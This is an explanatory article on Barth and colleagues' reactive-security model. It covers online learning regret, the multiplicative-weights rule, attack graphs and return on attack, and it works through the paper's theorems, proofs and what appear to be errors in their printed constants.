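# Reactive versus proactive defense: the online-learning argument and its bearing on machine learning security

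## Reactive and proactive defense, and how online learning compares them

Anyone who protects a system has more weak points than money or staff to cover them, and must decide where to put the protection. A proactive defender decides before attacks occur, by analysing the system and its likely attackers, while a reactive defender decides only from attacks already observed. Suppose a shop has a front door, a back door and one night guard, whose hours the owner can split between the two doors. A proactive owner inspects the building, judges that a burglar would prefer the unlit back door, and gives it most of the hours before anyone has tried to break in. A reactive owner waits for a break-in and then moves hours to the door the burglar used.

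Security professionals mostly recommend proactive defense. So do many researchers who study attacks on machine learning systems. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, for example, advise designers to simulate attacks on a system before deploying it. However, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who only reacts can do nearly as well, on average, as one who knew the whole system and committed in advance to the best possible fixed defense. The proof applies to a particular reactive strategy from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory.

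### The conventional wisdom

Security consultants joke that the easiest client to win is one who has just been attacked. InformIT's *Building a Roadmap for Securing Your Enterprise* repeats the joke to criticize most organizations for acting only after the damage is done. It adds that patching an old system once an intruder has the customer records does not restore customers' trust.

Kark, Penn and Dill (2008), analysts at the research firm Forrester, made a similar complaint about chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security, in *2008 CISO Priorities, The right objectives but the wrong focus*. They wrote that the handling of vulnerabilities and threats had "stayed very reactive" because security staff treated it as a purely operational chore. In their account, firms that write their own software can either wait until someone exploits a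 flaw and then fix it, or build security in early and remove flaws before attackers find them. They put the savings from starting early at up to thirtyfold, but did not compare the losses of proactive and reactive firms.

John Pironti, a consultant whose 2005 article Barth and colleagues cite alongside the Forrester report, also advised proactive security, but partly as a way to spend less. Interviewed by Goldman (2009) for *Use Risk Management to Make Security Proactive*, he recommended protection where an attack is likely and would seriously harm the business, and less of it elsewhere. He mentioned data centers that have bulletproof glass although nobody expects a frontal assault on them.

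Barth and colleagues also want to avoid waste, but they conclude that this favors reactive defense. A defender who relies on forecasts spends money on attacks that may never come, whereas a reactive defender spends it on attacks that have actually occurred. They write that advocates of proactive security often equate reacting with "myopic bug-chasing", or rushing to fix whatever hole the last intruder used. They agree that bug-chasing probably fails, but they deny that it is the only way to react.

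Barth and colleagues circulated the paper as a preprint in December 2009, presented it at the Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference in Tenerife in January 2010, and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2012.

### Online learning and regret

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker learns the result of each one only after making it. "Online" means that the events arrive one at a time. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the problem with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes the same sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well each has been doing. He cannot know in advance which friend will be luckiest, but he wants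 to finish the season with roughly the winnings he would have had if he had given that friend every stake.

In its general form, the problem has n options and T rounds. In each round, the learner divides one unit of money, time or probability among the options. Each option's loss, a number between 0 and 1, is then revealed, and the learner incurs the average of these losses, weighted by the shares. The learner must see every option's loss, including the losses of options that received little. Poorer feedback changes the best achievable result, and how it does so is a separate research subject, according to the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019).

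The theory assumes nothing about where the losses come from. Ordinary statistical forecasting assumes that the future resembles the past, for instance that each day's outcome is drawn from the same distribution. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) drops this assumption and analyzes the worst case, and Freund and Schapire allow an opponent to set the losses after seeing how the learner has divided its weight among the options. This makes the theory attractive for security, because an attacker who studies the defense, like a burglar who studies a guard's rota, does not follow a fixed distribution.

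On such terms nobody can promise a small loss, since the opponent may make every option bad. The theory therefore promises a small regret:

regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single option

Here the "best" option is the one that, in hindsight, would have lost the least if used in every round. Allowing a fixed division among several options would not make the standard harder to meet, because the loss of a fixed division is an average of the single options' losses and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If the average regret per round falls to zero, the learner does as well in the long run as someone who knew the entire sequence in advance but had to make the same choice in every round.

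Regret compares a learner only with the best fixed choice, so when every fixed choice does badly, a learner with no regret does badly too. The comparison also keeps the opponent's moves the same, so it doesn't account for how a burglar would have behaved if the guard had followed a different rota from the start.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

One simple rule achieves low regret. Give every option a weight of 1. In each round, divide the unit in proportion to the weights. Once the losses are known, update each weight:

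new weight = old weight × β^loss

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the learner picks beforehand. An option that lost nothing keeps its weight, and an option that lost the full 1 keeps only the fraction β of it. With β = 0.9, ten full losses leave an option with about 35% of its original weight. Freund and Schapire derived this version from an earlier algorithm by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace similar ideas back to the game theory of the early 1950s and list several fields that came upon the rule independently.

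The proof that it works is short. Follow the sum of all the weights, which starts at n. When the learner has a bad round, the heavily weighted options must have had a bad round, so the sum drops: in each round it shrinks at least by the factor 1 − (1 − β) × (the learner's loss). Yet the sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best option alone, which at the end is β raised to the power L\*, where L\* is that option's total loss. A large loss for the learner would push the sum below this floor. Taking logarithms gives

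learner's total loss ≤ (L\* × ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β)

A β close to 1 keeps the first part near L\* but makes the second part large, since a learner who shifts weight slowly takes long to find the good option. A small β has the opposite fault. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, balance the two by setting β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / T)), and obtain

average regret per round ≤ √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T

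For long sequences the first term dominates, so the average regret is of the order of √((ln n)/T), and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The number of options matters little because it enters through a logarithm. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.012 for two options and 0.038 for a thousand. Freund and Schapire (1999) showed in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, the source of Barth and colleagues' bound, that the guarantee holds against any opponent and for any finite number of rounds.

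### Two doors and a well-informed burglar

The shop example shows why the average falls. The owner has two options, a guard at the front or at the back all night, and an option loses 1 whenever the burglar comes through the other door. Suppose the burglar knows the owner's rule and always takes the door with fewer guard hours.

If an owner posts the guard all night at whichever door the burglar used last, the burglar can alternate doors and never meet the guard. After 100 nights the owner has lost 100, while a guard who stayed at one door would have lost 50. The average regret is 0.5 per night and stays there however long this continues. Any rule that commits the whole guard to one door has the same problem if the burglar knows the rule. Arora and colleagues find a corresponding factor of two in their analysis. A forecaster who always follows the weighted majority of a panel of experts may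 make roughly twice as many mistakes as the best expert, but the factor disappears if the forecaster instead chooses an expert at random in proportion to the weights. An owner who can divide the guard's hours between the doors gets the same benefit without randomizing.

Now suppose the owner uses multiplicative weights. On the first night the hours are split evenly, so the owner loses 1/2 whichever door the burglar takes. If the burglar takes the back door, the option "guard at the front" has lost, so its weight drops to β, and the back door gets a share 1/(1 + β) of the next night's hours, slightly more than half. The burglar then switches to the front, and the owner loses 1/(1 + β). The weights are now equal again, and the cycle repeats. Over each pair of nights the owner loses 1/2 + 1/(1 + β), while a guard who stays at one door loses exactly 1. With β set by the formula above, the totals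 are as follows.

| Nights | β | Owner's loss | Loss with the guard fixed at one door | Regret | Average regret per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.895 | 51.4 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.988 | 5,014.6 | 5,000 | 14.6 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9988 | 500,147 | 500,000 | 147 | 0.00015 |

When the number of nights grows a hundredfold, total regret grows about tenfold, so average regret per night falls to about a tenth. The burglar profits only from the owner's overreaction to the previous night, and an owner with a long horizon can react in small steps. If the owner had kept β at 0.5 throughout, the burglar would have gained an extra 1/6 on every pair of nights.

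The total regret still grows, and no rule can prevent that. Suppose the burglar chooses between the two doors by tossing a fair coin each evening. Every owner then loses half the nights on average, whatever rule they follow. But over 100 nights, the more frequent door comes up about 54 times on average, so a guard placed there in hindsight loses only about 46. The gap between the owner's losses and the guard's also grows with the square root of the number of nights. Freund and Schapire, relying on a lower bound by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, state that in general no rule can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor.

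### From regret to attack and defense

The contest over the two doors is a zero-sum game: whatever one player loses, the other gains. The value of the game is the smallest average loss a player can guarantee against a perfect opponent, here 1/2 per night. An owner who uses multiplicative weights never does much worse than this value, and may do far better if the opponent is imperfect. If the burglar comes through the back door nine nights in ten, an owner who splits the hours evenly between the doors still loses an average of 1/2 per night, while the average loss of one who uses multiplicative weights approaches 0.1.

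A competitive ratio is one result divided by another, whereas regret is the difference between them. Barth and colleagues define the attacker's return on attack (ROA) as the attacker's payoff divided by the attacker's cost. Their competitive ratio is the ROA against the reactive defender divided by the ROA against the best fixed proactive defense. At a ratio of 1.1, the attacker earns 10% more per unit of cost against the reactive defender. Barth and colleagues prove that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the contest lasts long enough, even when the defender discovers the routes into the system only as attackers use them.

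Their claim assumes that the defender can observe attacks, survive them and move the budget around at little cost. Under those conditions, they argue, a measured response to the whole record of attacks comes close to the best plan anyone could have fixed beforehand, and the defender doesn't have to guess what attackers want. They concede that reacting suits catastrophic attacks badly, because the defender may never get to use what it learned. Advocates of proactive defense can build on that concession by arguing that early losses, though negligible in a long-run average, may ruin the defender, and that an analyst who finds a weakness first can close it before an attacker exploits it.

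## The 2010 model: an attacker, a budget and a rule for moving it

Barth and colleagues model the system as an attack graph. Its vertices are states an attacker can bring about, and its edges are steps from one state to another. One vertex might represent the attacker controlling a company's web server and another the attacker controlling its database, with an edge between them because a network connects the two machines. An attack is a path from a fixed starting vertex, such as the open Internet.

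### Payoffs and costs

Each vertex has a reward, which measures how much the attacker gains by reaching that state. The starting vertex has none, so an attacker must take at least one step to earn anything. An attack's payoff is the sum of the rewards along its path. An intruder who takes over the web server and then steals card numbers from the database earns both rewards.

The defender has a budget B and divides it among the edges. If d(e) is the amount spent on edge e, and w(e) is the attack surface of that edge, then

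attacker's cost = the sum of d(e) / w(e) over all edges on the path

An edge's attack surface is the amount of budget needed to raise the cost of crossing it by one unit. Barth and colleagues compare an edge to a hallway that the defender walls up with bricks. A wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Six units of budget make an edge cost 6 to cross if its attack surface is 1, but only 2 if its attack surface is 3.

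The attacker's success has two possible measures:

profit = payoff − cost

ROA = payoff / cost

ROA over many rounds is the total payoff divided by the total cost. Barth and colleagues mostly use ROA because profit makes sense only if the attacker's costs and the defender's budget are in the same units.

Barth and colleagues took the return-on-attack (ROA) ratio from Cremonini and Martini's *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective*, which used it to measure how much a defense discourages attackers. In that paper's invented example, a firm chooses between hardened operating systems and intrusion-detection software. Detection gives the firm a better return on its money, 2.33 compared with 1.5. But hardening gives the attacker a lower ROA, 2.5 compared with about 6.6, because the paper assumes that hardening averts 75% of the losses and detection only 33%. Barth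 and colleagues likewise hope that an attacker with a low enough ROA will move on to another target or start a legitimate business.

### Why no edge is ever closed

In this model the defender can influence the cost of an attack but cannot stop it. The attacker always completes the chosen path and collects its payoff. Doubling the budget on an edge doubles the cost of crossing it, but no finite budget makes the edge impassable.

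Much real security work, by contrast, is all or nothing. Installing a patch or revoking a password closes one way in completely, and a partly installed patch achieves nothing. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) models this kind of defense for Active Directory, the standard system for managing accounts and access on Windows networks. The defender can block a limited number of edges outright. If each block takes an administrator an hour, an eight-hour day allows eight. Some edges are off limits because the organization needs them for its normal work. Choosing the best edges to block is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, even when all attack paths are short. The paper's algorithms still solve the problem on artificial networks with tens of thousands of vertices by exploiting the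 networks' similarity to trees.

Barth and colleagues accept that a step function, in which spending has no effect until it reaches the price of the patch, would better describe a single vulnerability. But each edge in their model represents many vulnerabilities. They take the viewpoint of a chief information security officer, who can assign a quarter of an employee's time to one class of flaws in a web application. At that level, they argue, the many small steps combine so that the effect of spending rises gradually.

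They also argue that an officer can never fully defend anything, because people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate. They cite Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* for this, but it makes a weaker claim. Rescorla looked for a decline in the discovery rate for particular versions of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, found no clear trend, and concluded only that the data could not exclude a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. The rate at which people reported its oldest flaws fell over seven and a half years, but slowly, and half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

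A slow decline is enough to support the claim that defenders rarely run out of vulnerabilities to fix. It doesn't establish that an attacker's cost rises in proportion to the defender's spending, which neither study measured. That proportional relationship is a simplification, and Barth and colleagues call it a technical assumption that needs to hold only for modest changes in the budget.

### What each side knows

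The game runs for T rounds. In each round, the defender divides the budget, then the attacker picks a path, pays its cost and collects its payoff. Afterwards, the defender learns the attacker's path and the attack surface of every edge on it. The attacker, the reactive defender and the proactive defender differ in what they know and what they can change.

| Player | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|
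| Attacker | The defender's rule and the current division of the budget | The path, every round |
| Reactive defender | The edges that attackers have already used, and their attack surfaces | The division of the budget, every round |
| Fixed proactive defender | The whole graph, including every attack surface and reward | Nothing after the first round |

Barth and colleagues let the attacker see the budget so that the defense does not depend on secrecy. They also do not assume that the attacker is rational. An attacker may overlook a lucrative path or attack at random, and the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of attacks.

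The reactive defender never learns the rewards. By definition, this defender spends nothing on an edge until an attacker has used it, so every edge costs the attacker nothing to cross the first time. The defender needs a reliable way to reconstruct attacks, which Barth and colleagues imagine as a post-mortem analysis of intrusion logs.

Real attacks do not always follow a single path. A thief may need both a stolen password and a stolen phone to take the next step. To cover such cases, Barth and colleagues replace edges with Horn clauses, logical rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and paths with chains of rules in which earlier steps establish each rule's conditions. They also show that several independent attackers are mathematically equivalent to one random attacker who uses each edge with a probability proportional to the number of attacks that include it. Their results hold in both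 versions.

### Perimeter defense and defense in depth

A proactive defender who expects a rational attacker will choose the allocation that minimizes the attacker's best ROA. In some graphs this allocation matches standard security advice.

Suppose only one vertex has a reward, such as the patient records in a hospital's network. The attacker will take the cheapest path to the records, and the defender wants to make that path as expensive as possible. A cut is a set of edges that every path to the records must cross. The defender's best strategy is to find the cut with the smallest total attack surface, Z, and spend the whole budget, B, on it, giving each edge an amount proportional to its attack surface. Crossing any edge of the cut then costs B/Z.

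Suppose three entrances with attack surfaces of 2, 3 and 4 lead into the hospital's internal network, and two links with attack surfaces of 1 each lead from there to the records. A defender with a budget of 18 can make an attack cost 18/9 = 2 by guarding the entrances, or 18/2 = 9 by guarding the two inner links. This is perimeter defense, the principle behind putting a firewall between an organization and the Internet, although here the best perimeter is around the records.

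No other allocation does better. The proof uses the largest possible flow of traffic from the start to the target in which no edge carries more than its attack surface. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this flow equals Z. Suppose each unit of traffic incurs the attacker's cost, d(e)/w(e), on every edge e it crosses. Each edge carries at most w(e) units, so it adds at most d(e) to the total cost, and the total over all edges is at most B. The average cost per unit is therefore at most B/Z, so at least one path costs the attacker B/Z or less.

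Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, give the same advice under a different assumption. In their model, spending x on an edge cuts the attacker's chance of crossing it to e^(−x). Chances multiply along a path, so the exponents add up as costs do in the 2010 model, and a defender with one asset to protect should again spend only on a smallest cut. However, they show that people with a well-documented bias, overrating small probabilities and underrating large ones, often spend elsewhere. In one of their examples, the attacker must cross a single edge at the start and another at the end, with a choice of two branches in between. The best defense puts the whole budget on one of the end edges. A defender with a fairly strong bias (0.5 on their scale, where 1 means no bias) puts a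 third of the budget on the four edges of the two branches. Any one attack crosses only half of those edges, so a sixth of the budget is wasted.

Perimeter defense stops being optimal when the attacker can earn a reward before reaching the main target. In the data-center example of Barth and colleagues, the Internet leads to a front-end web server with a reward of 1, and the web server leads to a database with a reward of 9. The attacker can stop at the web server or continue to the database for a total reward of 10. The web server has an attack surface of 1 because it runs a complex application. The database accepts only simple queries and has an attack surface of 1/9, so each unit of defense budget spent there raises the attacker's cost nine times as much as a unit spent on the web server. The figures in the example correspond to a total defense budget of 2.

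| Budget on web server | Budget on database | ROA if the attacker stops at the web server | ROA if the attacker continues to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 10/(1 + 9) = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/2 = 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1/0, unbounded | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 |

A defender who guards only the web server gives the attacker an ROA of 5, and one who guards only the database lets the attacker take over the web server at no cost. The even split keeps the ROA at 1 for both attacks. Moving budget in either direction raises the ROA of one of them, so the even split is the best fixed defense. Security experts use the term "defense in depth" for protecting several successive layers.

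### Algorithm 1

To find these allocations in advance, a defender must know the graph and the rewards. The reactive defender has neither and follows a version of the multiplicative-weights rule, which Barth and colleagues call Algorithm 1:

1. Before the first attack, spend nothing, because no edges are known.
2. After each attack, add any newly used edges to the list of known edges.
3. Give each known edge a score equal to the number of attacks that have used it, divided by its attack surface.
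4. Give each known edge the weight (1/β)^score, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the whole budget among the known edges in proportion to their weights, and return to step 2 after the next attack.

The rule treats each edge as an option in online learning. A unit of budget on an edge the attacker has just used would have cost the attacker 1/w(e), while a unit on an unused edge would have had no effect. The rule therefore reinforces edges that attackers use, especially those cheap to defend. With β = 0.9, one attack on the data center's database multiplies the weight of the database edge by about 2.6 and that of the web-server edge by only 1.1.

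The rule can find the even split in the data center without any information about the rewards. Suppose the attacker always chooses the attack with the higher ROA. When the web server has less than half the budget, the attacker stops there, adding 1 to the web server's score. When the web server has more than half, the attacker continues to the database, adding 1 to the web server's score and 9 to the database's. The attacker ends up stopping at the web server eight times for every attack that reaches the database, and the scores stay close together. With β = 0.99, the web server's share eventually stays within about two percentage points of one half.

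A proactive defender could run nearly the same method as Algorithm 1 on simulated attacks. *Design is as Easy as Optimization*, by Chakrabarty, Mehta and Vazirani, studies how to spread a budget over a network so that its cheapest route becomes as expensive as possible. One of its methods repeatedly finds the cheapest route under the current allocation and multiplies the weights along it. Getting within ε of the best allocation takes on the order of (ln n)/ε² repetitions, where n is the number of edges. Algorithm 1 uses the routes that real attackers choose instead of simulated ones.

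### Overreacting on two edges

The shop with two doors is much like a graph in this model with two parallel edges leading to one target, each with an attack surface of 1. Barth and colleagues use this graph to show that no reactive rule can match the best fixed defense exactly. The budget is 1 and β is still 1/2. The attacker always takes the less defended edge, or edge 1 when the two are equally defended.

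| Round | Budget on edge 1 | Budget on edge 2 | Edge attacked | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |

The first two attacks cost the attacker nothing because the defender doesn't yet know the edges exist. After that, the costs alternate between 1/2 and 1/3, averaging 5/12, or about 0.417. A defender who split the budget evenly at the start and never moved it would have imposed a cost of 1/2 on every attack.

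Other rules give the following long-run averages against the same attacker, if each successful attack has a payoff of 1.

| Defense | Attacker's average cost | ROA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on the last edge attacked | 0 | unbounded |
| Algorithm 1, β close to 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Algorithm 1, β = 0.5 | 0.417 | 2.4 |
| Algorithm 1, β = 0.9 | 0.487 | 2.05 |
| Fixed even split | 0.5 | 2 |

Bug-chasing, which here means moving the whole budget to the last edge attacked, fails for the same reason as posting the guard all night at the burglar's last door. Barth and colleagues write that Algorithm 1 behaves much like bug-chasing when β is close to 0, but here it does better because it counts all past attacks. After every second attack the two edges have equal scores, so the defender returns to an even split. The defender can still overreact by shifting too much of the budget after a single attack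 and, as in the shop, a β closer to 1 keeps that shift small.

Reacting too little also increases the defender's losses. Suppose attackers used edge 1 fifty times and then switched permanently to edge 2. With β = 0.9, edge 2 gets less than 1% of the budget after the first attack on it and doesn't get half until after the fiftieth. This delay occurs because Algorithm 1 weights old and new attacks equally. Barth and colleagues advise security officers to discount past attacks exponentially, although their own algorithm does not.

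For their theorems, they let β depend on what the defender has seen so far:

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / (s + 1)))

where s is the number of attacks so far and k is the number of known edges. With two known edges, β is about 0.60 after two attacks, 0.74 after ten, 0.90 after a hundred and 0.96 after a thousand. If the defender knew a hundred edges after a hundred attacks, β would be only 0.77, since there would be more possibilities to tell apart. The defender thus reacts strongly while the record is short and more gently as it grows. On the two parallel edges, the cheaper of the two alternating attacks costs about 0.47 after a hundred rounds and 0.49 after a thousand, and the average cost approaches the 1/2 that the fixed even split would have imposed.

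## What the theorems guarantee and how they are proved

Against the attacker who alternates between two edges, Algorithm 1 eventually imposes almost the same average cost as the best fixed defense. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for every attack graph and every sequence of attacks. They give one theorem for attacker profit and another for ROA, and the defender follows the same rule in both.

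### The two guarantees

Theorem 1 limits how much more the attacker can earn per round against Algorithm 1 than the same attacks would have earned against a fixed proactive defense. For a graph with n edges,

average profit against Algorithm 1 − average profit against the fixed defense ≤ B√(ln n / (2T)) + B(ln n + m) / T

where B is the budget, T is the number of rounds and m is the mean of 1/w(e) over all the edges. Both terms on the right shrink to zero as the contest goes on. The first shrinks more slowly, so it matters most in a long contest.

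The limit applies to every fixed allocation, including the best one in hindsight. Even a proactive defender with a perfect map of the system could not identify that allocation in advance.

Theorem 3 concerns ROA over the whole contest. For any α greater than 0,

ROA against Algorithm 1 ≤ (1 + α) × ROA against the fixed defense

provided that

T ≥ ((13/√2) × (1 + 1/α) × W)² × ln n

where W is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting vertex. The budget does not appear in the condition because doubling it doubles both the reactive defender's possible shortfall and the cost that a fixed defense can impose.

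Rubinstein summarizes the two theorems in his doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*: the profit or ROA from attacking the reactive strategy approaches that from attacking the best fixed one. Barth and colleagues add, without giving the proof, that similar results hold when the reactive strategy is compared with a proactive defender who may change the allocation a fixed number of times.

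### Turning attacks into a game matrix

The proof of Theorem 1 translates the contest into the online-learning problem with n options, so that the regret bound for multiplicative weights applies. The attacker's payoff depends only on the path, so a given attack has the same payoff against both defenders. Subtracting one profit from the other cancels the payoffs and leaves only the costs, which is why the defender doesn't need to know the rewards.

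Barth and colleagues then write the costs as a matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each possible attack. An entry is −1/w(e) if the attack uses edge e, and 0 if it does not. It represents the defender's loss from putting one unit of budget on that edge. Losses are negative because a cost to the attacker is a gain for the defender. If the defender divides a budget B among the edges, the average of an attack's column, weighted by each edge's share of the budget, equals −cost/B for that attack.

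The regret bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so the next step is to add 1 to every entry. For two parallel edges with attack surfaces of 1, this gives the following losses.

| Where the budget goes | Loss if the attacker uses edge 1 | Loss if the attacker uses edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Edge 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

These are the losses of the shop owner who posts a guard at one of two doors. Adding the constant doesn't change how the defender divides the budget, because it multiplies every edge's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the budget is divided in proportion to the weights. It doesn't change the regret either, because it raises the losses of the reactive defender and of every fixed defender by 1 per round. Multiplying the regret bound by B converts it back to costs.

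This step works only if every attack surface is at least 1. An edge with an attack surface of 1/9, like the database in the data-center example of Barth and colleagues, has an entry of −9, which becomes −8 after the addition. The defender can fix this by changing units. If the attack surfaces of the web server and the database become 9 and 1 instead of 1 and 1/9, and the budget becomes 18 instead of 2, every attack costs the same as before and the losses lie in the required range. But the limit on regret, which is proportional to B, becomes about nine times as large. The defender must also know roughly how small an attack surface can be to choose the new units, although in the model the defender learns each attack surface only after an attack.

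Barth and colleagues take their regret bound from *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* and print its leading term as √(ln n / (2T)), but Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper gives √(2 ln n / T) for the same β, which is twice as large. The proof based on the sum of the weights also gives the larger figure. It has one term of √(ln n / (2T)) because the learner takes time to find the good options, and an equal term because the learner overreacts to individual rounds. The printed theorem seems to omit one of the two. Profit still converges with the larger constant, but the guarantee takes longer to become useful.

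### Edges the defender has not seen

The regret bound assumes that the learner knows all the options from the start, but the reactive defender discovers edges one attack at a time. Barth and colleagues therefore compare Algorithm 1 with a hypothetical informed defender who also responds to attacks using multiplicative weights but knows every edge before the first round. The informed defender initially allocates B/n to each edge.

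According to the proof, Algorithm 1 spends at least as much as the informed defender on any edge that attackers have already used, because it divides the same budget among fewer edges. It falls behind only when an attacker uses an edge for the first time and finds no budget there. The informed defender would have had at most B/n on that edge, since an unused edge's share can only fall. Each first use therefore saves the attacker at most B/(n × w(e)). Adding up these savings for all edges gives B × m, the last part of the limit in Theorem 1.

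For two parallel edges with a budget of 1, the total is 1, because the attacker's first two attacks cost nothing, whereas each would have cost about 1/2 against the informed defender. With a thousand such edges, the total would still be 1, because the informed defender could have put only a thousandth of the budget on each. Not knowing the map makes little difference in this comparison because a defender who has the map but doesn't know where attackers will go must spread the budget thinly.

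The argument has a gap, however, because it assumes that both defenders use the same β. In the theorem, Algorithm 1 recalculates β after every attack, while the informed defender uses a single β suited to the whole contest, so Algorithm 1 reacts more strongly in the early rounds. Over 10,000 rounds against the alternating attacker, the informed defender's total cost exceeds that of the best fixed defense by 14.6, and Algorithm 1's exceeds it by 29.3. The two defenders therefore differ by almost 15, although the proof limits the difference to 1.

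The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, since its limit on the total shortfall is about 61. Standard proofs for learners that change β over time also show average regret falling at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√T, but the theorem's exact constants are less certain.

The next table shows how much more the attacker earns per round against Algorithm 1 than against the best fixed defense, on the two parallel edges with a budget of 1. The last column is a direct calculation for the alternating attacker.

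| Rounds | Limit in Theorem 1 as printed | Limit with Freund and Schapire's constant | Alternating attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

If each attack has a payoff of 1, the alternating attacker averages 0.5 per round against the best fixed defense. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the same attacker averages about 0.509 per round against Algorithm 1.

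### From a difference to a ratio

The proof for ROA needs one more step because ROA is a ratio, and a small difference between two costs can be proportionally large when both costs are small. Barth and colleagues therefore show that a good fixed defense always imposes a substantial total cost.

Every attack must cross at least one edge leaving the starting vertex. A perimeter defense on those edges therefore imposes a cost of at least B/W on the attacker in every round. The best fixed defense for a given sequence of attacks does at least as well, so it imposes a total cost of at least BT/W over T rounds.

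Let C be the total cost that Algorithm 1 imposes, C\* the total cost that the best fixed defense imposes on the same attacks, and R the limit on the difference between them. The payoffs cancel again, this time by division, so

ROA against Algorithm 1 / ROA against the best fixed defense = C\*/C ≤ C\*/(C\* − R)

C\* grows at least in proportion to T, and R only in proportion to √T, so the ratio approaches 1. It is at most 1.1 once R is no more than one eleventh of C\*.

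On the two parallel edges, W is 2 and C\* is at least T/2. With the limit as printed in Theorem 1, R is about 10.8 after 240 rounds and C\* is at least 120, so the ratio is at most 120/109.2, or just under 1.1. With Freund and Schapire's constant, guaranteeing a ratio of 1.1 takes about 750 rounds, whereas the condition printed in Theorem 3 requires about 28,000.

Most of this discrepancy comes from a rounding step at the end of the proof. Barth and colleagues solve a quadratic inequality for √T, and the solution contains the square root of a quantity that is at most 25 times ((1 + α)B)², so the root is at most 5(1 + α)B. Their constant of 13 results from using 25 instead of 5. With 5, the 13 in the condition becomes a 3, and the requirement drops to about 1,500 rounds. Even 5 is larger than necessary, since the correct multiple for two edges and α = 0.1 is about 1.4. The mistake makes the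 theorem weaker than it could be, but not false. The condition is loose enough to remain sufficient even if Freund and Schapire's larger constant replaces the printed one.

B/W can itself understate the cost a defender can impose on attackers. In the hospital's network it equals 2, but guarding the two inner links makes every theft of the records cost the attacker 9. The proof has to use the lower figure because an attacker might stop just inside an entrance, even for no reward. If attackers always went all the way to the records, the best fixed defense would impose 4.5 times the cost, and the same guarantee would hold after about a twentieth as many rounds.

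### Why no reactive defender can be much faster

A better algorithm could reduce the delay but not eliminate it. Barth and colleagues prove this with an attacker who picks one of the two parallel edges at random in each round. The expected total cost of the attacks is at most T/2, however the defender divides a budget of 1.

A fixed defender who happened to put the whole budget on the more frequently attacked edge imposes an expected total cost of about T/2 + 0.4√T. Since this is true on average over all sequences of coin tosses, there must be at least one particular sequence on which the reactive defender falls behind by that much. The ratio on that sequence is at least

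(T/2 + 0.4√T) / (T/2) = 1 + 0.8/√T

To bring the ratio down to 1 + α, the defender needs about 0.64/α² rounds. The number of rounds in Theorem 3 also grows as 1/α² when α is small. Barth and colleagues conclude that Algorithm 1 converges as fast as any reactive defense can on this graph, up to a constant factor, and they say the argument extends to graphs with more edges.

In their introduction, they say less exactly that the contest must last at least on the order of 1/ε rounds for a ratio of 1 + ε. This is correct as a minimum, but it suggests that making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds, when it actually takes a hundred times as many.

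The following figures are calculations from the stated bounds for the two parallel edges.

| Basis of the calculation | Rounds for a ratio of 1.1 | Rounds for a ratio of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in Theorem 3 as printed | 28,000 | 2.4 million |
| Same condition with 3 in place of 13 | 1,500 | 127,000 |
| Theorem 1 with Freund and Schapire's constant | 750 | 57,000 |
| Theorem 1 as printed | 240 | 15,000 |
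| Minimum for any reactive defense | 60 | 6,400 |

Against the alternating attacker, Algorithm 1 reaches a ratio of 1.1 after 56 rounds. The minimum of about 60 rounds is higher because it comes from a less favorable sequence of attacks.

How long 750 rounds would take depends on how often an organization suffers and analyzes an attack. At one attack a day, they would take about two years, but at one a week they would take more than fourteen, and the organization's network would have changed many times by then.

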